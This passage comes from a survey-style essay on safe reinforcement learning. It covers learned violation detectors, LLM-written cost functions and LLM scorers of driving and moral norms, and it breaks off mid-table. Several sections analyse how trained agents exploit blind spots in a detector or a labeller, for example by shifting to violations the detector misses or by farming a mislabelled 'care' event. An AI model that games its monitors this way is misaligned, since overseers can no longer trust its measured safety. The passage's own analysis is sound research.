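Dong and colleagues wrote more than 200 rules. Some limited visits, distances or order, while others required a running total, such as when the agent has 20 health points and loses 3 on grass and 2 on lava. Breaking a rule ended the episode. The researchers trained three constrained algorithms, each once with the true cost and once with TTCT's predictions, and trained PPO with no cost. "Violations" is the share of episodes in which the agent broke its rule.

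| Algorithm | Cost used | Grid reward | Grid violations | Robot reward | Robot violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 2.55 | 88% | 0.23 | 32% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | True | 2.71 | 61% | 0.22 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | TTCT | 2.70 | 28% | 0.23 | 19% |
| CPPO-PID | True | 2.00 | 40% | 0.35 | 35% |
| CPPO-PID | TTCT | 2.01 | 28% | 0.36 | 11% |
| FOCOPS | True | 1.53 | 58% | −0.63 | 41% |
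| FOCOPS | TTCT | 1.52 | 48% | 0.02 | 10% |

The predicted cost works better than the true one, apparently mostly because it also assigns costs to the steps before a violation. When Dong and colleagues removed those earlier costs, PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate in the grid rose to 56%, close to the 61% with true costs. The earlier costs also count towards the limit, so if both versions had the same limit, TTCT's was in effect stricter.

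Even the best agents in the grid broke their rule in more than a quarter of episodes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method did not eliminate violations and may be unable to.

Lou and colleagues tested transfer on LavaWall, a grid where a wall of lava with one gap separates the agent from its reward. With no further training, TTCT's predictions led to a violation rate comparable to that with true costs. This is encouraging, but lava was already a hazard in the original grid, so the test is better evidence of transfer to new layouts than to new rules. They report no test on rules left out of training.

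TTCT does not remove the hand-coding entirely either, because somebody had to define the kinds of violation. The program that wrote the training rules had to recognise when a run broke each kind of rule. TTCT learned to imitate this program and to extend it to natural phrasing, which is useful.

### How the price of a violation changes

Lou and colleagues set the penalty for a violation with the multiplier $\lambda$ from the first section, which they adjust after each round of training. The only difference is that the average cost they compare with the limit is now predicted.

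Suppose the limit is 2 violations per episode, the step size is 0.1, and the penalty per violation starts at 0. If the agent averages 7 violations per episode in the first round, the penalty rises by 0.1 × (7 − 2), to 0.5. Averages of 5 and then 3 in the next two rounds raise it to 0.8 and then 0.9. An average of 2 leaves it at 0.9, and an average of 1 lowers it to 0.8. A shortcut across lava that gains 0.7 in reward and causes one violation is worth taking when the penalty is 0.5 but not when it is 0.8, so the agent gives it up during training.

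The limit applies to an average, so it cannot guarantee that each action is safe, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. The average is also calculated from predicted violations, which may differ from the real ones.

### Violations that the detector misses

Suppose a detector misses 20% of violations and never raises a false alarm. The designer allows 1 violation per 100 episodes, but the multiplier responds only to detected violations. If there are $v$ real violations per 100 episodes, the detector reports $0.8v$, so the policy reaches the limit when $0.8v=1$. This allows $v=1.25$ real violations per 100 episodes, 25% more than the designer intended.

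False alarms have the opposite effect. If the detector catches a share $h$ of violations and raises $f$ false alarms per 100 episodes, a limit of $d$ reports permits

$$v=\frac{d-f}{h}$$

real violations. With half a false alarm per 100 episodes, the figure drops from 1.25 to about 0.63. With a whole one, the false alarms use up the limit by themselves. The price then keeps rising until the agent also avoids the harmless situations that set off the detector, possibly by hardly moving.

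The published detectors tend to raise more false alarms than they miss violations. TTCT's detector caught 98.2% of violations, but only 80.8% of its alarms were correct, so there were about 82 real violations for every 100 alarms. At those rates, the limit would be stricter than intended.

However, these rates can change during training, because the policy determines which violations occur. For example, the detector for the grass-and-lava rule might catch 95% of violations that happen soon after the grass and 20% of those that happen much later. If 80 of every 100 violations are early at first, the detector catches 76 of those and 4 of the 20 late ones, which gives the 80% above. With a penalty of 1 per detected violation, the average penalty is 0.95 for an early violation and 0.2 for a late one. If touching the lava earns 0.5 in reward, training removes the early violations and keeps the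 late ones. The detector then catches only 20% of violations, so the same limit permits 5 real violations per 100 episodes.

The agent doesn't need to know that a detector exists. Training favours behaviour with a high reward and a low predicted cost, and an undetected violation has both. Reports also become less frequent as the agent shifts to late violations, so the multiplier may fall and further reduce the penalty for the remaining violations.

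The percentages in this example are invented, but Dong and colleagues found that detection got slightly worse once trajectories became very long. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) studied agents trained on rewards from vision-language models and found that rewards granted by mistake did more harm than rewards wrongly withheld. Missing a violation is like granting a reward by mistake, since the agent keeps what it gained by breaking the rule.

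Violation rates fell, so exploitation did not cancel out TTCT's benefit, but it may account for some of the remaining violations. Dong and colleagues measured the detector on a set of trajectory–rule pairs, and the trajectories in their data came from a random policy, which is not trained to exploit blind spots. Measuring the detector again on the trained agent's own runs would show whether it misses violations more often.

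### Cost functions written as code

An LLM can also write the cost function once, as a program that people can read. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, give an LLM a description of the task, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost code. It writes several candidate cost functions, to which the researchers add some imperfect ones written by people. The system checks the syntax, and a person rejects functions that contradict the requirement. An agent then trains briefly with each candidate $f_i$, the LLM helps to score the results, and the scores $s_i$ become weights:

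$$f=\sum_i s_i f_i$$

The LLM receives the best combination so far and writes new candidates, and the cycle repeats.

E2CFD adds the resulting function to the reward as a penalty, without a multiplier, so the size of the penalty must again be chosen. E2CFD uses trial runs to choose it, much as Roy and colleagues used a grid search. That search broke down as requirements were added, and E2CFD's experiments involve only one requirement, to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. Wang and colleagues leave multiple constraints to future work.

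In simulation, an agent trained with ordinary PPO entered a hazard 0.22 times per episode. An agent trained with E2CFD did so between 0 and 0.039 times, depending on the length of the trial runs and which scoring function the LLM had written. The version with no hazard entries reached the goal every time and took about 60% longer to train than PPO. But the hazards never moved, so a cost function could succeed by penalising fixed places on the map, without identifying hazards in general.

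A successor, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), deals directly with missed violations. Its system, PROCO, trains agents from recorded data containing no violations, as might come from a robot whose operators always stopped it in time. PROCO prompts the LLM to write a cost function that is stricter than the rule, so that states close to a violation count as violations too. The function has to flag all of up to 100 known unsafe samples, and the share of safe samples it flags has to fall within a set range. If it fails, the LLM gets feedback and tries again.

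PROCO also learns to predict what happens after each action. It uses these predictions to simulate runs that end in violations, and learns from those runs which states make a violation unavoidable, such as a robot moving too fast towards an obstacle.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. With FISOR, the best of the three, the number of tasks with acceptably low cost rose from 0 to 15, and the average normalised cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60. The average normalised reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14. Some of that loss is unavoidable when the original agent earned its reward by ignoring the rule, but a drop this large suggests that the agents often did little of the task. Safety got worse when the researchers removed either the instruction to be strict or the test on known samples.

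That test is better than trusting the LLM's first answer, but it can't rule out misses. A function that misses 3% of violations would still catch all of 100 independent sample violations about 5% of the time, and PROCO's LLM can revise its function after failing, so it gets more than one chance to pass. The samples also come from past data, while the trained agent may find new ways to break the rule.

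### Scoring images against a written hazard

Other recent methods look for warning signs before a violation. A simulator usually reports a collision cost only when the car hits something. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) proposed using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to score each camera image against sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They fed the score into the multiplier as an early warning. In the medium setting of a driving simulator, the share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 41% to 26%. The easy and hard settings showed no such benefit.

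Three months later, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, examined the mechanism and found no evidence of early warning. The update they tested was based on

$$g=(J_C-d)+\eta_2(\bar c_{\text{vlm}}-\tau)$$

where $\bar c_{\text{vlm}}$ is the average hazard score and $\tau$ is a reference level. The multiplier stops changing when $g=0$, so the extra term only moves the limit from $d$ to $d+\eta_2(\tau-\bar c_{\text{vlm}})$. With their settings on a simulated racetrack, it tightened a limit of 25 by about 0.001. Averaging also discards the order of events, so even a perfect warning could not have told the learner which moment was dangerous. And the scores were no use as warnings anyway, because on the racetrack they did not rise before collisions.

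The results on the road had changed too:

| Setting | Very high cost, without CLIP | Very high cost, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The benefit now appeared in the hard setting, and results in the easy setting had become clearly worse. Two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 7 to 8 percentage points, so chance probably explains part of the change. The improvement in the hard setting may also come from cars driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no collision cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. Tetteh and Fleming tested their own explanation thoroughly, and few of the other systems have had a comparable check.

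### Rules that remain untested

In experiments by Lou and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, the agent gets one applicable rule per episode. A household robot or a car has a long list of rules and must first work out which ones are relevant. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) trains a model to choose rules from a written list based on the task and scene. It warns that the model may select irrelevant rules or leave out critical ones, and adds a separate inspector to catch such errors. If a rule is left out at this stage, breaking it never produces a cost, however good the detector is.

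Yang and colleagues imposed several rules at once by adding their masks together. This works when the agent can obey all of them. If one rule forbids lava, another forbids water, and every route crosses one or the other, the sum doesn't establish which rule takes priority. Conflicts are hard even when the constraints are numbers rather than text. *CORMA* (2026) trained agents to meet several numerical limits at once and tested them on combinations they had not seen. A version without the component that merges the constraints exceeded its limits on seven of nine tasks. The full method did better, but numerical limits still don't specify which legal duty yields when two conflict.

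*Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several agents that must follow written rules together, and reports fewer violations for comparable rewards. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) presents a method for inferring the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, which could help when nobody has written the rule down. The paper tests this method in a small text-based navigation world.

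*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained a single safety model to enforce many written constraints. The model partly generalised to new constraints of a familiar type, such as avoiding a different obstacle, but it performed worse on constraints unlike those in training and could not handle new types. It also did not guarantee compliance.

Legal language would combine most of these difficulties. A traffic rule may forbid crossing a solid line except to pass an obstruction, and then only when it is safe to do so. The rules in the grid experiments name visible things and countable events, so the researchers could measure violations with short programs that check with certainty whether the agent broke a rule. No such program exists for "when it is safe to do so", so people would have to label examples, and they would sometimes disagree. Without those labels,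 nobody could calculate how many violations a detector misses, or tell whether the agent had learned the rule or only what the detector overlooks.

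## An LLM that scores driving decisions during training

The detectors in the previous section estimate whether an agent has broken a particular rule. An LLM can also judge more generally how good an action was, and its score can be used directly in the reward. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this on simulated highways, comparing an RL policy, an LLM that drives by itself, and a hybrid in which the LLM scores each action during training. After training, the hybrid policy drives without the LLM, so it reacts as fast as any other RL policy, but it keeps any bad habits it learned from the scores.

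### The prompt and the three formulas

The car drives in highway-env, a simple simulator of multi-lane traffic. At each step it can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It observes its own speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes. The learner is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

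During training, Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B receives a short prompt about each action. The prompt lists the car's speed and the time to collision in its current lane, the action, and the same two numbers after the action. The model must reply with a single number from 0 (very unsafe or inefficient) to 10 (excellent). The instructions are to put avoiding collisions first, favour about 30 metres per second if that is safe, and value smooth, human-like driving.

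Both are small open models that run on one graphics card, which matters because 50,000 training steps need about 50,000 scores. The DQN also stores old steps and, with the published settings, learns from each one about 60 times on average, so one odd score affects many updates.

The simulator's own reward $R$ rises with speed and falls after a collision, and the simulator rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. Anvar and colleagues divide the LLM's score by ten to get $s$, which has the same range, and combine the two in three ways:

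$$\begin{aligned}\text{Added:}\quad & r=R+\lambda s,\qquad \lambda=1\\ \text{Averaged:}\quad & r=0.5R+0.5s\\ \text{Centred:}\quad & r=R+(s-0.5),\ \text{then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1}\end{aligned}$$

They describe the added, averaged and centred rewards as a direct bonus, a balanced mixture and a correction for bias, but the formulas are nearly the same. Before rescaling, the centred reward runs from −0.5 to 1.5. Adding 0.5 and halving rescales it to 0–1 and gives $0.5R+0.5s$, which is the averaged reward. The added reward is twice that. According to Farama's *Rewards*, part of the simulator's documentation, scaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. It can still affect how well a neural network learns, so the added version might train differently from the other two. The averaged and centred versions should differ only by chance, unless the code differs from the published description.

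### Results over 100 episodes

Anvar and colleagues trained the RL and hybrid policies on a lighter version of the highway task, then tested every controller for 100 episodes on each of three tasks. An episode counts as a success if the car doesn't collide. The speed score is 0 for an average of 20 metres per second or less and 1 for an average of 30 or more. After 50,000 training steps, RL alone succeeded in 89% of episodes on the highway task, 79% on the lighter version and 73% when traffic had to merge. The highway results were:

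| Controller | Success | Speed score | Lane changes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 89% | 0.68 | 4.47 |
| Qwen alone | 87% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Gemma alone | 91% | 0.07 | 0 |
| RL with Qwen, added | 91% | 0.32 | 2.07 |
| RL with Qwen, averaged | 57% | 0.78 | 7.83 |
| RL with Qwen, centred | 80% | 0.70 | 8.22 |
| RL with Gemma, added | 95% | 0.23 | 2.45 |
| RL with Gemma, averaged | 99% | 0.26 | 1.15 |
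| RL with Gemma, centred | 97% | 0.22 | 0.68 |

With RL alone, the car averaged 26.8 metres per second. Adding averaged scores from Gemma lowered its speed to 22.6, and it almost never crashed. With averaged scores from Qwen, its speed rose to 27.8, and it changed lanes nearly eight times per episode and crashed in 43% of episodes. The prompt, the formula and the learning algorithm were the same for both models, so an engineer who tested the method with one model could not assume that the result would hold for the other.

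Qwen's averaged run was less safe and faster than both RL alone and the LLM alone, although the paper's abstract describes the hybrids as consistently falling between the two.

Some of the gap between models may be due to chance in training. Qwen's averaged and centred runs nominally had the same reward, yet their success rates were 57% and 80%. With 100 episodes each, that difference is too large to be explained by which episodes were sampled. Chance differences between training runs and inconsistent scores are more likely causes. Anvar and colleagues report a single random seed, 42, for the RL baseline and no spread over repeated training runs for the hybrids.

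Gemma's caution looks more robust. Across all three tasks, the six Gemma hybrids (three formulas, two training lengths) had success rates of 84 to 100%, and no speed score was above 0.48. The six Qwen hybrids had success rates of 46 to 96% and speed scores of 0.26 to 0.81.

The method looks strongest early in training. After 20,000 steps, RL alone succeeded in only 63% of highway episodes, while the version with Qwen's scores added succeeded in 92%, with a speed score of 0.57. That version was about as safe as RL alone after 50,000 steps, but it drove more slowly. The gain did not always last. The centred version with Qwen fell from 96% success after 20,000 steps to 80% after 50,000, whereas RL alone became safer with more training.

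RL alone also became slower as it became safer, with its speed score falling from 0.83 to 0.68. This suggests a comparison that the experiment didn't include, with an RL agent that has a higher collision penalty. If that agent could also reach 99% at a speed score of 0.26, using the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model would have had the same effect as raising the penalty.

### Why the cars slowed down

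The LLMs drove most cautiously on their own. On the lighter highway task, Gemma succeeded in 94% of episodes at a speed score of 0.05, or 20.5 metres per second, although its prompt set a target of about 30 when safe. The prompt also included guidance to speed up only if the time to collision ahead was above 3 seconds and, if it was below 2, to prefer a neighbouring lane where it was above 3.

Anvar and colleagues describe three situations in which they think a person would have acted more boldly than the LLMs did in most of their answers. At 25 metres per second with 6 seconds to collision, both models held their speed. At 28 metres per second with 8 seconds to collision, Gemma sped up and Qwen did not. In the third situation, the car had 1 second to collision ahead and on the left, but 4 seconds on the right. The guidance favoured moving right, but both models braked. Three situations are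 a small sample, but the lane-change counts also suggest caution, since Gemma never changed lanes in 300 test episodes.

Small LLMs often didn't apply explicit written guidance, even when they had the numbers needed to do so. The prompt was partly responsible, because it put safety first in bold type and allowed slowing down when unsure, which left a cautious model little reason to reach 30.

A cautious scorer can easily outweigh the simulator's incentive to drive fast. In the simulator's source code, Farama sets the default weights at −1 for a collision, 0.4 for full speed and 0.1 for the rightmost lane. Rescaling maps the range from −1 to 0.5 onto 0 to 1. Going from 20 to 30 metres per second therefore adds at most

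$$\frac{0.4}{1.5}\approx 0.27$$

to the reward for a step. The LLM's score can add anything up to 1 on the same scale. If the scorer rates slow driving 2.7 points out of ten above fast driving, it cancels the whole speed incentive. Nothing in the three formulas prevents this, because they lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which a later section explains.

The simulator's own reward also gives slow cars fairly high scores. A car doing 20 metres per second in the leftmost lane earns $1/1.5$, or about 0.67, for every step without a crash. At 30 metres per second it would earn 0.93. A crash ends the episode, so the car loses all later rewards. Episodes in the lighter task last 30 seconds, with one decision per second. Without discounting, the slow car collects 20 in total if it doesn't crash, and the fast car has to survive for about 21 seconds to match it.

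The simulator creates all the other vehicles at the start of an episode and adds none later. If they average 25 metres per second and the car drives at 20.5, the gap grows by 4.5 metres every second, or 180 metres over a 40-second episode. Anvar and colleagues show an image of this, with the other vehicles so far ahead of a slow car that it has almost nothing to collide with. They acknowledge that this may make cautious driving look safer than it is. On a real motorway, faster vehicles would keep arriving from behind.

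Driving slowly worked less well in merging traffic, where the success rate fell to 75% for Gemma driving alone and 31% for Qwen driving alone. The Gemma-trained hybrids still had success rates between 91 and 98% after 50,000 steps, but their speed scores were about half that of RL alone.

An LLM scorer can lead an agent to drive cautiously or aggressively, depending largely on the wording of the prompt. *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 in the same simulator. At each step the LLM chose an action, and the RL agent got a bonus if it had chosen the same one. With a general prompt, the trained agent sped up in 10% of its actions, compared with 42% for an ordinary DQN. A prompt that prioritized efficiency raised this to 84%, and one that prioritized safety cut it to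 under 1%. Users can apparently get roughly the balance of efficiency and safety they want by changing the prompt, but they would have to measure the effect of each wording.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares several rewards built with language models. A method that described only dangerous situations gave the car too little incentive to drive. Two methods in which an LLM wrote the reward as code had collision rates of 77% and 93%.

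### What the scorer could not see

The scoring prompt covers only the car's current lane. The car observes the time to collision in the lanes on either side, but the LLM never receives those numbers, so it can't tell whether a lane change was reckless when it began. If the new lane is clear ahead, the change looks excellent, even if the car cut in just in front of someone. This may partly explain the frequent lane changes and crashes in Qwen's averaged run, although Gemma lacked the same information and produced a car that hardly changed lanes.

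The LLM receives only two speeds, two times to collision and the name of an action. A programmer could write a formula to score decisions from these inputs, like Braoui and colleagues' penalty based on time to collision. Anvar and colleagues did not test such a formula, so their results can't show that the LLM's general knowledge of driving helped.

They measured collisions, speed and lane changes, but not compliance with any traffic rule. By these measures, a car that stays in the left lane at 20 metres per second while other cars have to go round it is a complete success. The simulator could have supplied some measures of compliance, such as time spent in the rightmost lane, which its default reward already encourages. The experiment is about driving style, and it is relevant to rules mainly because a score from 0 to 10 is an easy way to put a written instruction into a reward.

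### Repeating the score

Anvar and colleagues do not report how often a model gave the same score when it scored the same step twice. Most of the evidence on this comes from LLMs that grade text, and the results vary a lot.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had LLMs judge the same items three times. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as one of the driving scorers, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases when comparing two chatbots' conversations. *ODRPO* (2026) also reports that Qwen3 gave inconsistent scores for identical inputs, and warns that this could destabilise RL training.

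Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, may make its scores more consistent. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found at least 95.5% agreement over five runs at temperature zero for every model and prompt, with small models such as Gemma2 9B more consistent than large ones. But when Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 twice at temperature zero in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, its verdict changed on 21.2% of items. The overall score moved by only about a point, which hid the changes, but they matter for RL because it learns from the individual scores.

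An LLM can score consistently and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models with the same local software that Anvar and colleagues used. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores in three runs for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, while the nine human raters agreed almost perfectly. Both models scored too high, by 23 and 10 points out of 100.

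For RL, consistent errors are the more serious kind. Suppose the score is

$$s=s^{*}+b+\varepsilon$$

where $s^{*}$ is the score the step deserves, $b$ is the model's systematic bias in that kind of situation, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages zero. The learner is estimating an average return, so over many similar steps the random errors tend to cancel. They make learning slower and less stable, which is bad enough in a run of 50,000 steps. The bias doesn't cancel. If a model always rates slowing down too highly, more training only teaches the car to slow down more reliably.

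Averaging $n$ scores for each step divides the typical random error by $\sqrt{n}$, if the errors are independent, but does not change $b$. The gains in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests were small. On a task of spotting factual errors in summaries, a majority vote of three raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%.

Switching to a different model changes the bias itself. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), LLM judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time but with other models only 76%, and the choice of judge may do more damage than randomness within one judge. The steady difference between Gemma's cars and Qwen's fits these findings.

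The closest test of repeated scoring in RL comes from Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, who trained teams of simulated agents on cooperative tasks. Their LLM compares the situations before and after an agent's action several times and picks the better one for the team. A small network then learns a value $\sigma$ for each situation, so that

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sigma(s')-\sigma(s))}}$$

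matches the share of answers that favoured the later situation $s'$ over the earlier one $s$. The agent's reward is the difference $\sigma(s')-\sigma(s)$. If nine answers in ten favour the later situation, the difference is about 2.2. Six in ten gives about 0.4, and an even split gives zero, so an LLM that can't make up its mind has little influence.

Lin and colleagues' agents learned faster and earned more reward than agents trained with hand-written rewards, and the method still worked with smaller, more error-prone LLMs. However, it would not correct for an LLM that rates slowing down as better ten times out of ten, because such consistent answers would look perfectly confident.

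### Stronger scorers and traffic law

No published experiment seems to have repeated Anvar and colleagues' comparison using a leading model as the scorer. The closest is *XMind* (2026), which uses GPT-6 Astra in the same simulator, with the same five actions and heavier traffic than the default, and measures both collisions and average speed. But the model drives the car itself, with the help of a memory, so the experiment doesn't test it as a source of reward. Even a more capable model may not be enough. When GPT-5.2 revised a steering reward for Azarafza and colleagues, its first attempt also reduced the car's progress.

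Training a model specifically to score driving decisions looks promising. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a scorer that takes the front-camera view and a planned path, and rates the path on several measures, including legality. A path that runs a red light gets 0 for legality, one that crosses a solid line gets 0.5, and one that does neither gets 1. Open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and no special training judged legality correctly 59 to 81% of the time and collisions 30 to 64% of the time. The trained scorer, with 1 billion parameters, reached 97.6% on legality and 80.6% on collisions.

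The legality figure calls for some caution because the reference answers came from another model, Qwen3.5-35B. If that model misreads a traffic light, the smaller scorer learns the same mistake, and the test counts it as correct.

Chen and colleagues then used the scores to train driving policies. They added the scorer's ratings for legality and route-following to a reward that a program computes from exact scene data. On three driving models, the no-collision score rose by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points and the progress score fell by 0.2 to 0.8. In a separate driving simulator, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 27.2%. When the scorer's predictions replaced the computed reward, the success rate was only 20.8%, but still above the 14.5% before any RL.

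So the scorer worked better when added to the computed reward than when replacing it. It is still unknown whether the cars broke fewer traffic laws, because the results don't include a count of red lights run or solid lines crossed, the two violations that the legality score penalises.

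## LLM judgements of social and moral norms as a training signal

In the systems described so far, people specified what mattered, such as letting ambulances through or keeping off lava. But many norms are never written down. Someone who sends a robot to fetch a key wouldn't think to tell it not to break a vase on the way, and no list of everything it shouldn't break, wake or step on would be complete. LLMs are trained on a great deal of text about what people mind, so researchers have tried using their judgements as a reward, relying on the LLM to supply the norms as well as to judge whether the agent has followed them.

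### A vase on the shortest path

Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, ran an early and very small test of this idea with GPT-3.5. An agent in a 10 × 10 grid has to pick up a key and leave through a door. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each step before that costs a little. The grid also contains items that have nothing to do with the goal. Each has a fixed description of what happens if the agent touches it, such as "breaking a vase". GPT-3.5 influences training in three ways:

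1. **Reward.** The prompt casts GPT-3.5 as a "socially and morally aware person" and asks it to rate the event from −10 (most undesired) to 10 (most desired). The rating becomes the reward for that event. Breaking a vase got −3.
2. **Precaution.** Before each move, the agent gets ratings for any items in the four neighbouring cells. A rating of −3 makes it avoid that cell with a probability of 30%, and a rating of −10 makes it avoid the cell every time.
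3. **Comparison.** After every ten episodes, GPT-3.5 reads what happened in two past episodes and picks the better one. The program then slightly raises the learned value of each action in that episode.

In the first world, a vase stands on the shortest path. An agent using ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected return from each action in each state, hit the vase 215 times in 300 test episodes. With GPT-3.5's help, the trained agent never hit it. A hand-set penalty of −3 might well have kept the agent away from the vase too, but Wang did not test one.

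The second world has two routes, one that kills a person and one that breaks ten vases. Killing the person is rated −10 and breaking the ten vases adds up to −30, so an agent that sums the ratings should kill the person. When GPT-3.5 compared whole episodes, it preferred the broken vases, and the agent eventually stopped taking the route that kills the person. It's unclear how much the comparisons changed the agent's behaviour, because Wang also writes that the agent was already breaking ten vases in almost every episode when the comparisons began. That may be a mistake, since an agent trained on the ratings should have been killing the person.

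The third world contains a shower, a hamburger and a change of clothes. The agent went for all three when the prompt described a private space, but when it described a public one, the agent avoided the shower and the clothes and went only for the hamburger. The ratings depended on context, as social norms do. But a scale of appropriateness doesn't distinguish what is allowed from what is required, so a positive rating rewards the agent for taking a shower on its way to the door, even though showering in private is only allowed.

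Wang also asked 15 people to rate the five events used in the experiments. GPT-3.5's ratings matched the human average or fell within the spread of answers, except for eating in public. GPT-3.5 had interpreted this as eating in a restaurant, while some people had thought of public transport. This is a weak test of moral judgement. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of LLMs, warn that evaluations focus on matching human judgements in curated scenarios, which may not reveal the reasoning that real use requires.

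The descriptions Wang gave GPT-3.5 also stated that a vase would break. A household robot would have to notice the vase and foresee the damage itself. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether AI planners follow unstated norms while pursuing an ordinary goal. With Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, descriptions of the relevant parts of the scene improved compliance more than retrieved statements of general norms did. These models may therefore have more trouble noticing that a norm applies than knowing the norm.

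### Five moral theories and five kinds of vice

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, start with an agent that PPO has already trained for its task. GPT-4o-mini then judges the available actions from five moral viewpoints: consequences, duties, virtue, care and social justice. Each viewpoint divides a total belief of 1 among the actions. A formula $f$ combines the table of beliefs $B$ into a score for the chosen action $a$, and the agent trains on

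$$r=f_a(B)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the original. The second term discourages the agent from forgetting its task.

The formula comes from research on combining sensors, and it gives less weight to a viewpoint that conflicts with the others. That makes sense for a faulty sensor but is riskier for norms, because the only viewpoint against breaking a promise may be right. The beliefs must also add up to 1, so four equally terrible actions get 0.25 each, the same as four equally harmless ones.

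In one test, a robot crosses an 8 × 8 grid to fetch milk, past five crying babies that it should calm and six sleeping ones that it should not wake. The agent learned to do this almost perfectly, but a hand-written reward of +1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one worked better. GPT-4o-mini sometimes identified moving right as wrong because it would wake a baby, but still moved right to get closer to the milk, even when moving up would have worked just as well. Dubey and colleagues report that their method balanced conflicting goals much better than the alternatives in a driving task, where good weights are harder to choose by hand.

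Sagar, in *Patronus*, gives more detailed figures for text adventure games. Human annotators had already marked the morally significant events in these games. Qwen3-14B labelled each event for virtue or vice on five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The labels adjust the agent's estimate $Q$ of the return from an action:

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_i w_i\,(\text{vice}_i-\text{virtue}_i)$$

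Here $w_i$ is the importance of foundation $i$. With $\gamma=10$ and equal weights of 0.2, one vice lowers the estimate by 2. Sagar compared this agent with an agent that had no moral guidance and another guided by an older classifier that only separates acceptable from unacceptable actions.

| Agent | Share of game completed | Vice per 1% completed | Same, without *Enchanter* |
|---|---|---|---|
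| No moral guidance | 6.55% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older classifier | 5.00% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-14B's labels | 6.29% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The agent cut vice by about two-thirds with little loss of progress, although none of the agents got far. However, Sagar measured vice with the same labels that had guided the agent, which favours the method. Sagar personally checked 150 labels, agreed fully with 70.7% of them and judged 19.3% entirely wrong. Three labelling runs agreed closely, so most errors were probably consistent ones, which training can't average out.

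One such error occurred in the game *Enchanter*, which refuses to let players enter a dangerous area and warns them of the danger. Qwen3-14B labelled this response as an act of care by the player. One agent exploited the error heavily. Its average total for care was 2.65 across all five games but 0.0025 without *Enchanter*.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) instead steers a trained text-game agent as it acts, and reports fewer ethical violations. The steering doesn't change the trained policy, so mistakes in the steering aren't trained into it.

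### Penalties from a theorem prover

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), people write the norms and a theorem prover works out whether an action breaks them, without an LLM. Neufeld argues that the temporal logic used for shields suits simple safety constraints better than legal or ethical norms, which are full of definitions and exceptions. For example, a driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply this rule, a program needs a definition of "safe" and must be told that turning right counts as proceeding and that the permission overrides the ban.

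Neufeld tested the system on a small version of the video game Pac-Man. The player gets 500 points for eating all the food and 200 for eating a ghost, which is possible only after a special pellet turns the ghost blue. The norms say that Pac-Man must be benevolent. During training, the system handles each action as follows:

1. A program translates the current state into facts, such as where the blue ghost is, and adds the norms.
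2. The prover tries to show that the action is forbidden. Moving into the blue ghost's cell counts as eating it, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person is not benevolent, so the move is forbidden.
3. If the proof succeeds, the agent gets −1 in a second reward, kept separate from the game score. Otherwise it gets 0.
4. The agent learns a separate estimate of the future return for each reward. It considers only the actions with the best estimate for compliance and picks the one among them with the best estimate for score.

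Because compliance comes first, the size of the penalty doesn't matter. Doubling it doubles every compliance estimate and leaves their order unchanged. This removes the search for a penalty weight that caused so much trouble in the first section. (Neufeld also tried a weighted sum of the two estimates, which produced the same results.)

The supervisor can also run during play and block forbidden actions. Neufeld trained the agents for 9,000 games and tested them on 1,000:

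| Norms in training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
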